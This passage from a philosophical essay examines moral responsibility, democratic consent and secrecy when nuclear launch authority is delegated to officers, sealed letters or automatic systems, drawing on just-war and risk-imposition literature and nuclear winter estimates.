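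Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make some decisions of their own but are too young to be responsible for them. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) used the same comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and Simpson and Müller think Kony is clearly responsible for the resulting deaths. It is negligent to give a weapon to someone not competent to use it. They argue that the people who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon are responsible for its unjust killings in the same way.

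They do accept that an engineered system can cause deaths for which nobody is to blame. If a bridge collapses because a seven-ton lorry crossed it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is at fault. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is at fault, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is at fault, because a stronger bridge would have been a poor use of money.

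Simpson and Müller call the reliability required of a system its tolerance level. They say that some systems have a strict level, usually because failure would be too serious to permit. Someone is then to blame for every failure, unless they have a good excuse. A strict level seems right for a device that could start a nuclear war. The device could still fail, and anyone who built it would be accepting blame in advance for whatever went wrong. Simpson and Müller note that this burden can outweigh the value of a project.

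For battlefield robots they prefer a less demanding standard. The robots must endanger civilians less than human soldiers would, and the danger must be as low as technology allows. Public authorities would test the robots thoroughly and license them before anyone used them. This standard is sensible for a robot that attacks tanks, but it works poorly for a nuclear launch system because no one can test such a system realistically.

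In his reply to Sparrow, Himmelreich says a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen whenever she gave a certain order and would not happen if she didn't. A commander who sends an autonomous drone on patrol controls whether anyone faces the risk of being bombed by it, though not whether it bombs a particular column of soldiers. Himmelreich thinks this control can make her responsible for taking the risk.

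Suppose two leaders activate identical launch systems in similar crises. One system does nothing, and the other destroys a foreign country by mistake. On Himmelreich's view, the two leaders are responsible for the same thing. Many people would blame the second leader more, but a merit of his view is that the first must also explain her decision, since a lucky outcome doesn't show that the decision was good.

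Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps but argues that some of them are welcome. Human morality is often tragic, and people sometimes cope with a terrible choice by delegating it. Delegating to another person only passes on the burden. Delegating to a machine is less burdensome, provided people accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for the result.

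Danaher's argument has some force for the officers in a bunker, who would be spared an awful decision. It is much weaker for a mistaken launch, because killing the population of a country that has not attacked is not a tragic choice between two evils, and nobody benefits when no one is accountable for it. The responsibility gap might also make leaders less careful, since a leader who expects to be held responsible has a good reason to ask how the system could go wrong.

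### Many hands

Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would divide responsibility for an autonomous weapon among its creators and their civilian and military superiors. This avoids putting all the responsibility on one officer, but so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in 1980.

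The problem also arises without machines. Thousands of people maintain an ordinary nuclear force, and most of them could truthfully say that it would have worked without them. Thompson thought people should judge each official by what that official did, rather than put all the blame on the person at the top or on the organisation.

That works when someone did something wrong, but a group can also create an unacceptable danger while each member stays within a reasonable limit. Suppose ten teams each build one part of a launch system, and each accepts a 1 in 50,000 chance per year that its part will cause a mistaken launch. Each team can defend its own figure, but together they create a risk of about 1 in 5,000 a year, twice what the main break-even example for delegation allows. If someone had the job of adding up the risks and failed to do it, that person is to blame, and if nobody had the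 job, whoever organised the project is at fault.

A machine can make such a fault harder to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who is responsible when it fails. But someone may be guilty even when they are hard to identify, and a responsibility gap exists only when no one is guilty.

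### One mistaken launch in three versions

Suppose that during a crisis, one of a country's own warheads explodes by accident while soldiers are moving it near the capital. The explosion cuts the leader's communications but leaves her alive. Nobody has attacked, yet the country launches its missiles at its rival. This could happen in three ways. In the first, a fully automatic system launches the missiles. In the second, a crew in a bunker decides to launch them. In the third, the explosion has silenced the navy's transmitter, and a submarine commander launches them after opening a sealed letter that tells him to retaliate if the country has been destroyed.

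The table sets out what each group controlled and knew.

| Group | Fully automatic system | Deciding crew | Sealed letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Chose the launch rule, and could have foreseen that an accident would satisfy it | Chose the crew's instruments, and knew that the crew might get no outside news | Chose the checks to make before opening the letter, and knew that silence can have other causes |
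| Leader | Switched the system on, knowing that nobody could intervene later | Gave the crew its authority, knowing how little it might be able to find out | Wrote the instruction without knowing when or why anyone would read it |
| Staff | Moved the warhead, perhaps unaware that the system was on | Moved the warhead; selected and trained the crew | Moved the warhead; trained the commander |
| Operators | Kept the sensors working but had no part in the launch decision | Controlled the launch, and knew of the explosion but not its cause | Controlled the launch, and knew only that the signals had stopped |

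Nothing malfunctioned in the automatic version. The sensors detected a real explosion, the line to the leader was dead, and the device followed its rule. Under Matthias's ordinary test, the operator is responsible for a machine that behaves as specified, and the nearest thing to an operator here is the leader who switched it on. The designers share the blame if they never told her that an accident could trigger a launch. If they did tell her, she is to blame unless she had good reason to think that leaving the system off was more dangerous. The soldiers who moved the warhead may be to blame for the accident, but hardly for the launch if secrecy kept them from knowing that an accident could trigger it.

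Replacing the fixed rule with a trained program would give the designers a better excuse, since they might have been unable to predict how it would classify this explosion. It would not help the leader much. Filler argues that it is wrong to use a system, however sophisticated, in conditions where people cannot reliably understand how it will behave. On that view, the leader did wrong by relying on a system that nobody understood well enough.

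When a crew decides, its members seem to be the clearest culprits, because they are identifiable people who chose to launch. They knew that they were unsure what had caused the explosion. If they were free to hold their fire and launched anyway, they are to blame, though fear and isolation would lessen their blame. If they had standing orders to launch under these conditions, much of the blame belongs to the people who gave those orders, even though a crew has a duty to refuse unlawful ones.

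Having a human in the loop may make it easier to blame the wrong person. Filler warns that senior leaders can claim they lacked knowledge and control, which shifts accountability to the lowest ranks. A court could easily convict a few frightened officers and look much less closely at whoever put them in a bunker with no way to find out what had happened.

The leader who wrote the letter has an unusual defence, which is that the commander did not do what she asked. She told him to retaliate if the country had been destroyed, and it hadn't been. He wrongly concluded that it had, but if the navy designed its checks carefully and he followed them, perhaps neither is to blame for that mistake.

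But the leader knew that someone might open the letter by mistake, and an instruction not to fire would have done no harm then. She instead left an order to kill with a person who might be unable to tell whether it applied. Since a secret order to retaliate adds little to deterrence, it is hard to see what could justify the danger. If she had written "use your own judgement", the commander would have been in the same position as the deciding crew.

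In each of the three versions, it could turn out that nobody is to blame. The designers would need to have found and disclosed every danger they reasonably could, the leader would need good reasons for accepting those dangers, and everyone else would need to have been careful. Since this could happen with a crew or a letter as well as a machine, it is not a special objection to automation. Even if nobody were to blame, the leader would still be answerable for having taken the risk.

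### When nobody is left to hold a trial

Sparrow's reasons for wanting someone to be responsible mostly assume that people survive the war. The victims' relatives need to know who is responsible, and the prospect of prosecution is supposed to restrain soldiers. After a large nuclear war, the leader, the designers, the crew and those relatives could all be dead, and there might be no court.

Punishment is a weak deterrent for a leader who delegates launch authority. She has no reason to fear a trial for retaliation that happens after her death. If the system launches by mistake while she is alive, the enemy's counterattack may kill her before she can be tried.

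Compensation for the victims is no more likely. Simpson and Müller suggest that a drug company may owe compensation for a rare side effect even if it was right to sell the drug. Matthias observes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society shares the cost, for instance through taxes and insurance. Both arrangements require a surviving economy. The first victims of a mistaken launch would also live in another country, whose people had never agreed to share the cost of the launching country's mistakes.

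Not every mistaken launch would end this way. A single missile might not lead to a general war, and countries outside the fighting could hold trials. But the larger the disaster, the less anyone can do about it afterwards. The leader would still be to blame if she had been reckless, even if no one survived. But accountability can prevent a disaster only if people exercise it before a launch.

### Accountability in advance

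In principle, Himmelreich's account lets people hold a leader accountable before any missile is launched. If she is responsible for taking a risk, others can demand an explanation as soon as she takes it.

The launch rule, the sensor settings and the decision to activate the system each need a named person who is accountable for it. So does the total risk, because otherwise ten teams can each be careful about their own part without anyone checking the combined risk. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They call this "blank check" responsibility.

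For nuclear weapons, that promise to take responsibility might be too easy to make. A minister who signs for a launch system risks little if he would be held to account only after an event that would probably kill him. Taking responsibility also doesn't give him control over the system. An owner should therefore have the power to disconnect it, and should lose the post for failures well short of a launch, such as a missed inspection or a false alarm that nobody investigated. The US Air Force did something like this at Malmstrom when it removed nine commanders after the cheating scandal, although no missile had been launched.

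Owners also need to record what they decided. Researchers trying to establish whether Perimeter had an automatic trigger lacked good public records and had to compare conflicting memories, even though there had been no nuclear war and several of the people involved were alive to answer questions. A useful record would list the false triggers the designers considered, which ones they decided to tolerate, who disagreed, and why the others overruled them.

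Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. The automatic launch in the example could be perfectly traceable, with a log giving the exact time of the explosion, the sensor readings and the moment the line went dead. An investigator could follow every step and still not know who decided that the device did not need to distinguish an attack from an accident.

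The same problem arises when a machine only gives advice. *AI In The Line Of Fire* opens with a fictional president whose artificial intelligence system recommends an undersea nuclear demonstration strike and puts the risk of escalation at 14.2 per cent. A complete log could show how the system reached that number, but it would not make anyone accountable for treating a one in seven chance of escalation as acceptable. A person has to make that judgement and defend it.

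Filler is right that a traceable decision may not be an accountable one. Accountability is also possible without a full trace, since the navy can relieve the sleeping captain without reconstructing every decision on the ship's bridge. But without a trace, it is hard to blame people fairly, and the person who loses her job may not be the one who made the mistake. Filler goes too far in claiming that any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. An institution can always name someone to explain what happened, but it cannot guarantee that someone will deserve blame, as with the bridge in the flood.

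The last requirement is review by people who did not build the system and will not benefit from its approval. Simpson and Müller's bridge has a public inspector for this reason. *AI In The Line Of Fire* argues that openness supports civilian oversight and lets reviewers examine a system's assumptions and biases as well as its outputs. Reviewers of a launch system would need access to its secret design, enough expertise to question it, and the authority to keep the system switched off until they were satisfied. They could ask, for instance, what the system would do if one of the country's own warheads exploded near the capital.

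Reviewers from the same service might share the designers' blind spots. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, treats responsibility for autonomous weapons as partly a matter of institutional design, and would prohibit those with no human in or on the loop. Adding a person would not replace the review, because an officer who can stop a countdown but cannot check the warning may do little to prevent the mistake and is one more person to blame afterwards. Reviewers could discover that problem early enough to give him a radio for checking the warning.

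## Consent and secrecy

Independent reviewers can inspect a launch system on the public's behalf, but their inspection does not give the public a say in whether the system should exist. A delegated launch could kill the delegating state's own citizens, the population that state threatens, and bystanders elsewhere, some of them not yet born. The state's citizens may have agreed to the arrangement in some sense and may gain from it, but the other groups have not agreed to it.

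### Guardians, soldiers and the right to authorise war

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought nuclear weapons offered probably the best case for guardianship, Plato's idea that a small group with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he contrasted guardianship with democracy, in which all citizens share in governing. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture drawn from the book, he argued that nuclear policy depends on technical questions and also on moral ones, such as how much risk of war is acceptable and when surrender would be better than fighting on. He saw no reason to think the few people who make the policy are especially good at answering the moral questions.

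Dahl also doubted that the experts' technical record justified much deference. As late as 1982, NORAD's warning centre had no reliable emergency power supply. Expertise also cannot settle a choice that combines uncertainty with a conflict of values. Dahl imagined two strategies. The first has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill almost all Americans. The second is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill perhaps a quarter of them. No expert can say which is correct. Delegating launch authority presents a similar choice, since it may make an attack less likely but its result worse.

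Dahl accepted that democracies must let officials decide many things, as long as the people can take the power back. Under guardianship, they have given it up for good and can recover it only by revolution. By this test, pre-delegation is compatible with democracy while an elected leader can still revoke it. Once an attack has cut the commander off from that leader, nobody can revoke it, and the commander is a guardian for the few hours that this lasts. A device that nobody can switch off is a guardian in the same sense.

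Dahl argued for democracy partly on the grounds that people who govern themselves can learn from their mistakes. This argument applies poorly to nuclear war, which may leave few people alive to learn. They could learn from false alarms and accidents instead, provided that the government tells them about these events.

Harvard professor Elaine Scarry makes a more radical objection in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argues that one leader's power to kill millions violates the American Constitution and the social contract. In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), she explains that Congress must declare a war, and then enough of the population must be willing to fight it. Nuclear weapons bypass both constitutional checks. She calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons because they let very few people kill very many.

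The second brake is the more original part of Scarry's argument. Her *War and the Social Contract* (1991) gives examples of soldiers using it. Desertions from the French army rose from 509 in 1914 to 21,174 in 1917, and whole regiments refused to man the trenches. In 1919 Winston Churchill wanted to send British troops into Russia, but told the prime minister that they would not obey. A government with nuclear missiles doesn't have to persuade an army to fight. In an interview quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Scarry thoughts* (2014), she says that nuclear weapons are closer to torture than to war, because torture involves no consent from the people it injures.

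Scarry probably makes conventional war sound more consensual than it is. Conscripts who disobey can face prison or a firing squad, and the French mutinies came only after nearly three years of heavy casualties. But mass refusal has sometimes restrained governments, and nothing comparable could restrain a missile launch.

Most of these objections apply equally to an elected president with launch authority. Delegation also removes the only decision-maker the public chose. Scarry saw this problem in the American submarine force, whose 35 unelected commanders were in a position to use nuclear weapons first. A machine would also remove the last soldiers who could refuse to launch. A duty crew preserves a little of that veto, but a handful of officers whom the state has selected for reliability can hardly stand in for a population.

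### Whether consent to a defence policy covers a hidden delegation

The usual reply to Scarry is that voters consent to a defence policy, not to each order given under it. They elect a government knowing roughly how it plans to defend them, and they can remove it if they disapprove.

Van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), argues that when legislatures approve nuclear budgets, they do not consent to any particular use of the weapons. Elections don't provide that consent either, because a candidate who wants to deter an enemy has to sound willing to launch whether or not she is. A voter who wants the threat but not the retaliation can't tell which candidates agree. Still, someone who votes for a candidate who promises to retaliate has at least accepted the risk that she means it.

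Consent to a general policy is meaningful only if voters can find out its main terms, and one of those is who may start a nuclear war. Similarly, a patient who agrees to an operation has agreed to many details that nobody explained, but not to a different surgeon from the one the hospital named.

Wellerstein points out that no American statute sets a procedure for using nuclear weapons or specifies who may order their use. According to public Air Force doctrine, the president has sole authority. A citizen who relied on such statements during the Cold War would not have guessed that President Eisenhower had given certain commanders the power to launch if he was unavailable, as Harvard Magazine recounts.

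The 1964 presidential election shows how secrecy damages consent. Barry Goldwater proposed giving NATO's commander some authority over smaller nuclear weapons, and Lyndon Johnson's campaign portrayed him as reckless. Johnson himself had secretly kept pre-delegation in force. The two policies were not identical, but anyone who voted for Johnson to keep the decision out of military hands was misled about his policy, so that vote cannot count as consent to pre-delegation.

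Ignorance alone doesn't invalidate consent. In a 1984 poll that Scarry cites, 81 per cent of Americans did not know that their country was prepared to use nuclear weapons first, but they could have found out, because officials had discussed this openly. Voters had no way to find out about a classified delegation.

France may be an intermediate case. In theory only the president can order a launch, but van Buuren reports that in wartime the power can apparently pass to an unelected *inconnu de province*, or "anonymous provincial". The state hides this person's identity so that an enemy cannot target him. Voters who know that the post exists can object to it, but they cannot hold its occupant accountable for nuclear decisions while his name is secret. Van Buuren considers the arrangement undemocratic for this reason.

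Soviet citizens never had the chance to consent to Perimeter, even tacitly, because they could not vote their government out. A government can claim that its citizens would have agreed to almost anything it keeps secret, and the people best placed to contradict it are those it has not told. This problem applies to the argument that Soviet citizens would have agreed to Perimeter if asked, since it might have protected them.

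There is also a democratic argument for delegation, as long as it is public. Van Buuren notes a paradox in insisting that only the elected leader may decide. Because the leader may have only minutes to live, the decision has to be made too fast to include anyone else. A state could relieve this pressure by openly letting named officials decide later. Another option, which India has chosen, is to delay retaliation so that there is time to reassemble a government after an attack. That preserves more civilian control, but it fails if the country can't form a government.

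### Holding civilians hostage

People threatened with nuclear attack have no vote in the state that threatens them. In *The Just War* (1968), the theologian Paul Ramsey used an analogy to explain what seems wrong with this. He imagined a holiday weekend on which nobody dies on the roads because every driver has found a baby tied to the front bumper of his car. Ramsey said this would be no way to regulate traffic even if it worked perfectly, because it uses innocent people merely as a means of restraining others. Nuclear deterrence likewise restrains a government by endangering its people.

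Ramsey thought it was permissible for a state to aim nuclear weapons only at military targets and rely on the unintended civilian deaths that would follow to deter the enemy. Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) helped to revive just-war thinking, disagreed, as Providence (2019) notes. He replied that a strategist who depends on those deaths to frighten the enemy is responsible for them and can't treat them as a side effect. This seems right, because Ramsey's threat would lose much of its force if the deaths didn't deter anyone.

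Walzer also thought that the babies were an imperfect comparison. A baby on a bumper is tied up, exposed and probably terrified. People living under a nuclear threat are hostages too, but nobody has had to capture them, and they can go to work and raise their children as usual. Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* describes Walzer as reluctantly approving of deterrence even though it rested on a threat to kill millions of noncombatants. Walzer thought the threat was defensible only because it prevented something so much worse.

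Deterrence does less harm when its hostages live comfortably, but their comfort does not mean they consent. They are also not quite as free as Walzer suggests. Van Buuren argues that a threat to punish a population for its government's decisions coerces the people, because it limits what they can choose through politics. This is true even under a dictatorship that already limits those choices, just as a teenager who fears both the police and his parents is under pressure from both, though either might be enough to stop him shoplifting.

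Thomas Schelling compared the balance of terror to the old practice of exchanging hostages to guarantee a treaty. Each population is safer if both governments are afraid. But rulers who exchanged hostages had usually made a treaty first, and the people at risk today include children, who could not have agreed to be hostages.

Some people think the hostages are not entirely innocent, because citizens share responsibility for what their country does. Dworkin answers in *Nuclear Intentions* that even the broadest idea of collective responsibility would not cover people in other countries who suffer from fallout or a nuclear winter. It probably does not cover all the attacker's citizens either, since a dictator's subjects have no more say in his attack than in the retaliation.

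In the 1980s, the philosopher Henry Shue tried to describe a more limited deterrent, aimed at military forces rather than cities. He later concluded in a 2004 essay that liberals could not justify weapons of mass destruction at all. Delegation makes his earlier proposal harder to carry out. According to Katayev, using Perimeter would have shifted the missiles from military targets to the enemy's economy, where more civilians live and work.

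Delegation also changes who can spare the hostages, since a leader or an officer in a bunker may decide not to fire but a device can't. If the system is automated, the hostages' safety also depends on it not mistaking an accident for an attack, and their own government may be unable to prevent such a mistake. Douglas Lackey argued in *Immoral Risks* (1985) that imposing such a risk on innocent people can be wrong in itself, whatever the government intends and even if no missile is ever launched.

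### Bystanders and risk imposition

Risk imposition means exposing people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Everyone does it, for instance by driving, so it can't always be wrong. Nuclear weapons impose risk on the whole world. Rohlfing (2023), in *The Myth of “Just” Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that a nuclear war could harm or kill billions of people outside the countries fighting it, through famine and the collapse of trade, power and food supplies.

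One way to justify a risk is to appeal to each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Johann Frick defends this approach in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), where he imagines a million children who will all die of a virus without a vaccine. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. About a thousand children would die if doctors used the second vaccine, but it still gives each child better prospects, so the doctors can justify it to every parent beforehand.

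Unlike the vaccine, delegation benefits some people and puts others at risk. To show how much this matters, we can add a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a mistaken launch to the main break-even example for delegation, in which an attack becomes less likely but retaliation becomes certain. Suppose each country has 200 million people and a strike kills half of them. Suppose also that a one-sided attack kills 1 per cent of bystanders, while a full exchange kills 5 per cent because more burning cities put more soot into the atmosphere. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented.

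| Group | Yearly deaths expected per 100,000 people, without delegation | With delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens of the delegating state | 50 | 25 |
| The population it threatens | 0 | 25 |
| Bystanders elsewhere | 1 | 2.5 |

Delegation leaves total expected deaths in the two countries at 100,000 a year, but moves half of them from the delegating country to the country it threatens. Only the delegating country's citizens have good reason to accept this in advance. A fifth of the threatened population's risk comes from mistaken launches, which can happen even if its government has done nothing wrong.

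The extra risk to each bystander is only 1.5 in 100,000 a year, but among seven billion people that means an average of 105,000 more deaths a year, more than the total for the two countries. Even if the system never launched by mistake, it would have to make attacks five times less likely, instead of two and a half times, to leave bystanders no worse off. A government that has never counted bystanders may think its system does as much good as harm when it does far more harm.

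Under the other approach, a risk must be justifiable to the people who end up suffering the harm. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Scanlon originally argued that someone's objection to a serious harm doesn't become weaker because the harm was unlikely, though he later gave probabilities more weight. Frick and others reply that his original view would forbid too much. Air travel will occasionally kill somebody on the ground, and that person loses far more than any passenger would lose by taking the train.

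Scanlon's earlier view is easier to reconcile with delegation than it first appears. It compares objections one person at a time. A bystander who starves after a nuclear war has a very serious objection to the system that made the war worse, but so does a citizen who would have died in an attack that the system could have prevented. When the objections are equally serious, Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to decide. The question is then whether delegation saves more people than it kills, counting bystanders and citizens equally.

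Frick adds a condition that affects crews and machines differently. When a policy has several stages, every deliberate act must be justifiable, at the time, to each person it affects. Choosing people by lottery for lethal medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects beforehand, but somebody would still have to force the losers into the laboratory. Similarly, officers who retaliate can't defend themselves by saying that their victims once faced only a small risk, because the harm is almost certain by the time the officers turn their keys.

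For a device, it is better to apply Frick's idea by asking whether a person could justify the launch at the moment it happens, even if no person is there to do it. The device should not be exempt from this condition just because nobody does anything more to the victims after switching it on. If a machine seized the losers of the lottery automatically, the experiments would be no easier to justify to them.

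People not yet born can't consent to risk, so others have to consider it on their behalf. Rohlfing discusses the political scientist Joseph Nye's standard that people alive today should leave later generations about as good a chance of survival as they have themselves, and similar access to other things that matter. Nye believes that states can keep the risk of nuclear war acceptably low. Rohlfing asks whether any man-made risk to humanity's existence is acceptable. She demands an end only to the risk of civilisation collapsing, not to all risk.

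Future people also benefit if a deterrent prevents a war, so their lack of consent doesn't settle the matter. But citizens today may gain decades of security from a system and then leave it to their grandchildren, who would have to rely on its ageing sensors against whatever adversaries exist by then. Each generation should therefore have to justify keeping the system rather than keep it by default. The loss of every future generation would be a different kind of harm, and a small chance of it might outweigh everything in the table.

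Some bystanders live in allied countries that host nuclear weapons. Van Buuren describes how nuclear weapons in the Netherlands were secretly replaced in the 1980s, despite the largest protests in the country's history. The Dutch could vote out their own government but not the American one, which controlled the weapons.

### The publicity test

Secrecy stops people from consenting, and it may also suggest that something is wrong with the policy itself. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the agent could not openly admit the principle behind it. He had in mind plans that would fail if people knew about them, because everyone would resist. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls required that the public know the principles behind a society's main institutions, so that citizens could see how others exercised power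 over them and decide whether they could accept it.

American pre-delegation does badly on this test. Telling the Soviet Union about it would not have defeated its military purpose, since an enemy who knows that commanders can retaliate has less reason to kill the president. The main risk of disclosure was that voters and allies would not accept the policy. Under pre-delegation, certain generals may start a nuclear war if they can't reach the president. This principle determines who governs in an emergency, so it is also the kind that Rawls thought citizens should know.

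The test is harder to apply to Perimeter. The Soviet government hid even its road maps and grain harvests, so hiding a bunker does not show that officials thought the system was wrong. But a mistaken launch could still have provoked a counterattack that killed Soviet citizens, who had no chance to object to the system. The secrecy damaged consent less than it did in America only because Soviet rule rested less on consent to begin with.

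Passing the publicity test doesn't prove that a policy is just, as Kant himself noted, because someone powerful enough can admit to anything. A state could announce a doomsday machine on television, for example. A policy can also fail the test without being unjust. If a British prime minister secretly forbids retaliation, her policy would fail if it became public, but it is a merciful one. She deceives her own citizens, who may resent it, but the deception exposes nobody to a retaliatory strike. A hidden policy deserves suspicion mainly when it adds to the danger that other people face.

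### Why keep a deterrent secret?

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but has not yet told anyone, because the premier wants to announce it the following Monday. An American bomber sets it off before then. The joke depends on the fact that a threat can't influence someone who has never heard of it.

The enemy might have learned of a secret delegation anyway, through spies or inference, in which case the secrecy mostly kept the facts from citizens, allies and bystanders. If the secret held, the arrangement was worse than Ramsey's traffic scheme, in which a baby tied to the front bumper at least makes the driver careful. Secret delegation is like tying the baby underneath the car, where the driver can't see it, which endangers the baby without making the driver more careful.

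There is a better explanation for Perimeter's secrecy, since the time argument works even if only the state's own leaders know about the system. The proposal to notify the adversary when activating the automatic mode also suggests that some officials meant to keep the system secret only until then. But a first announcement in the middle of a crisis might have looked like a bluff or preparation for war. An enemy who had known about the system for years would have been easier to convince.

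The Soviet Union may also have wanted to avoid admitting that its leadership was vulnerable. American officials could reasonably have worried that announcing pre-delegation would frighten allies, encourage the Soviet Union to do the same, or make the commanders targets. The danger to commanders is a military concern, but the possibility of frightening allies is a reason to debate the policy with them.

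Habit probably played a part as well. Van Buuren lists three respectable reasons for nuclear secrecy: preventing other states from building weapons, protecting the arsenal, and keeping threats credible. None of them sets a clear limit on secrecy, so officials can always justify hiding more, and they can use the same rules to avoid embarrassment. American authorities denied accidents and understated costs. American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public, by which time most of the voters who might have objected have died.

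### What a government may hide

The military case for keeping locations secret is strong. An attacker who knew where the reserve bunker or the command rockets were could destroy them first and make the arrangement useless. Names can deserve protection for the same reason, as with the French provincial, and the codes obviously do.

Detailed procedures are also worth keeping secret. If a terrorist group knew exactly which sensor readings would transfer authority to a bunker, it could try to produce them. If an enemy knew how long a crew waits for a signal, that might help it keep the crew waiting with a false one. Reviewers with security clearance should know these details, but publishing them would make everyone less safe, including bystanders.

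It is much harder to see how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the policy itself. A government could disclose that delegation exists, whether a person or a device makes the final decision, what kind of event activates the delegation, and who can revoke it. Anyone planning a decapitating strike would learn mainly that the strike might not work. Disclosure does carry some risk, since an enemy that knew a state had no delegation might find such a strike more tempting. That risk could excuse a state without delegation for being vague about whether it had any, but it does not excuse a state that has delegated.

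Britain comes close to this division. The public knows about the prime minister's letters to submarine commanders, but not what they say. Van Buuren considers the letters undemocratic because the orders are secret, and voters indeed can't judge instructions they will never read. But they can debate whether one person should write them, and they could elect a government that would abolish the practice. American voters in 1964 could not debate pre-delegation because they didn't know it existed.

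Scarry proposes that American presidents report each year how many times they considered using nuclear weapons. A similar report could cover whether any delegation was in force and how often a false alarm had nearly activated it. Other governments would read the report too, which would give the threatened population and bystanders their first chance to object. They would still have no vote, but their governments could ask for the system to be changed or switched off.

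## The moral weight of a decision that cannot be undone

Other governments can ask a state to switch off a delegated system, but this is useful only before the system has launched anything. Nobody can recall a missile in flight, and nobody can bring back or compensate the people it kills. A large exchange might also destroy the society that started it, along with countries that had no part in the war.

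A nuclear missile launch is irreversible partly by choice. Test missiles carry a device that lets safety officers destroy them by radio if they go off course. As far as is publicly known, nuclear states leave this device off the missiles they would fire in a war, largely because an enemy who learned the code could destroy the missiles in flight.

### How much a nuclear war might destroy

CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the abstract of a Stanford lecture by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, suggests that nuclear explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many as the explosions, but Toon considers the environmental deaths difficult to predict.

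Most of these later deaths would come from nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if burning cities sent enough soot into the stratosphere. Rain does not form that high up, so the soot would stay there for years, blocking sunlight and ruining harvests. Linked models of climate, crops and fisheries give these figures for three possible wars:

| War | Weapons used on urban targets | Soot | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
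|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, Russia and their allies | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest nuclear war modelled, temperatures over farmland fall by almost 15°C at worst, and the main crops provide about 90 per cent fewer calories three to four years after the war. About four in five people would run out of food, based on the 2010 population.

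The figures in the last column depend on human behaviour as well as the weather. In the models, countries stop trading food and use up their stores in the first year, and farmers do not switch to hardier crops. If people instead shared food equally across the world, wasted none and ate all the grain now fed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even after the 500-weapon war. Other assumptions make the figures too low, because the models leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser and have each country distribute food to keep as many people alive as possible.

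They also leave out the extra ultraviolet light that would come through a damaged ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of additional skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. Exposure raises a person's risk for life, so these deaths would continue for a century, long after ultraviolet levels had returned to normal.

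The number of weapons is also open to dispute. IPS Noticias' *Potencias nucleares modernizan sus arsenales ante creciente tensión militar* (2026) cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that military stockpiles held 9,745 warheads in January 2026, of which 4,012 were on missiles and aircraft and only 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert. A long war could use 4,400 by drawing some from storage, but a duty crew or a device can fire only what is ready. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, uses 2,000 warheads as its example of a large exchange.

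Scientists disagree most about how high the soot would rise, which matters because soot in the lower atmosphere washes out fairly quickly and has much less effect on the climate. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) finds that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally doubt it. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in an aggressive nuclear posture has shaped their judgement, but accepts that neither side is politically neutral and that real uncertainties remain. That interest is a good reason to check the laboratories' work, but it doesn't show how high the soot would rise.

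The National Academies, which did no modelling of their own, concluded that every step from the choice of targets to the effects on society adds uncertainty to the final estimate. A United Nations panel is also studying the question. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), from Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, described the panel's work as continuing in November 2026. Ross expects the panel's report in 2027. For now, five billion deaths is a possible result of a very large war, but nobody can confidently predict it.

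Judging delegation requires knowing how much of this harm the retaliation would add. A decapitating strike on a few command posts might start few large fires, in which case most of the soot would come from the retaliation and whatever followed it. According to one Soviet document, the surviving mobile launchers were expected to destroy only 80 American targets. But the smallest war in the table suggests that even about that many weapons used on cities could leave hundreds of millions of people without food.

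If the high estimates are right, they also weaken the case for delegation. Ross describes "self-assured destruction", an idea that draws on an argument by the astrophysicist Carl Sagan. Smoke from the attacked country's burning cities would spread around the world and endanger the attacker's survival, even if nobody retaliated. An attacker who believed this would have a strong reason not to strike, whether or not the other side had delegated launch authority. But this belief would do less to deter a small strike on the leadership, the kind of attack delegation is mainly meant to prevent.

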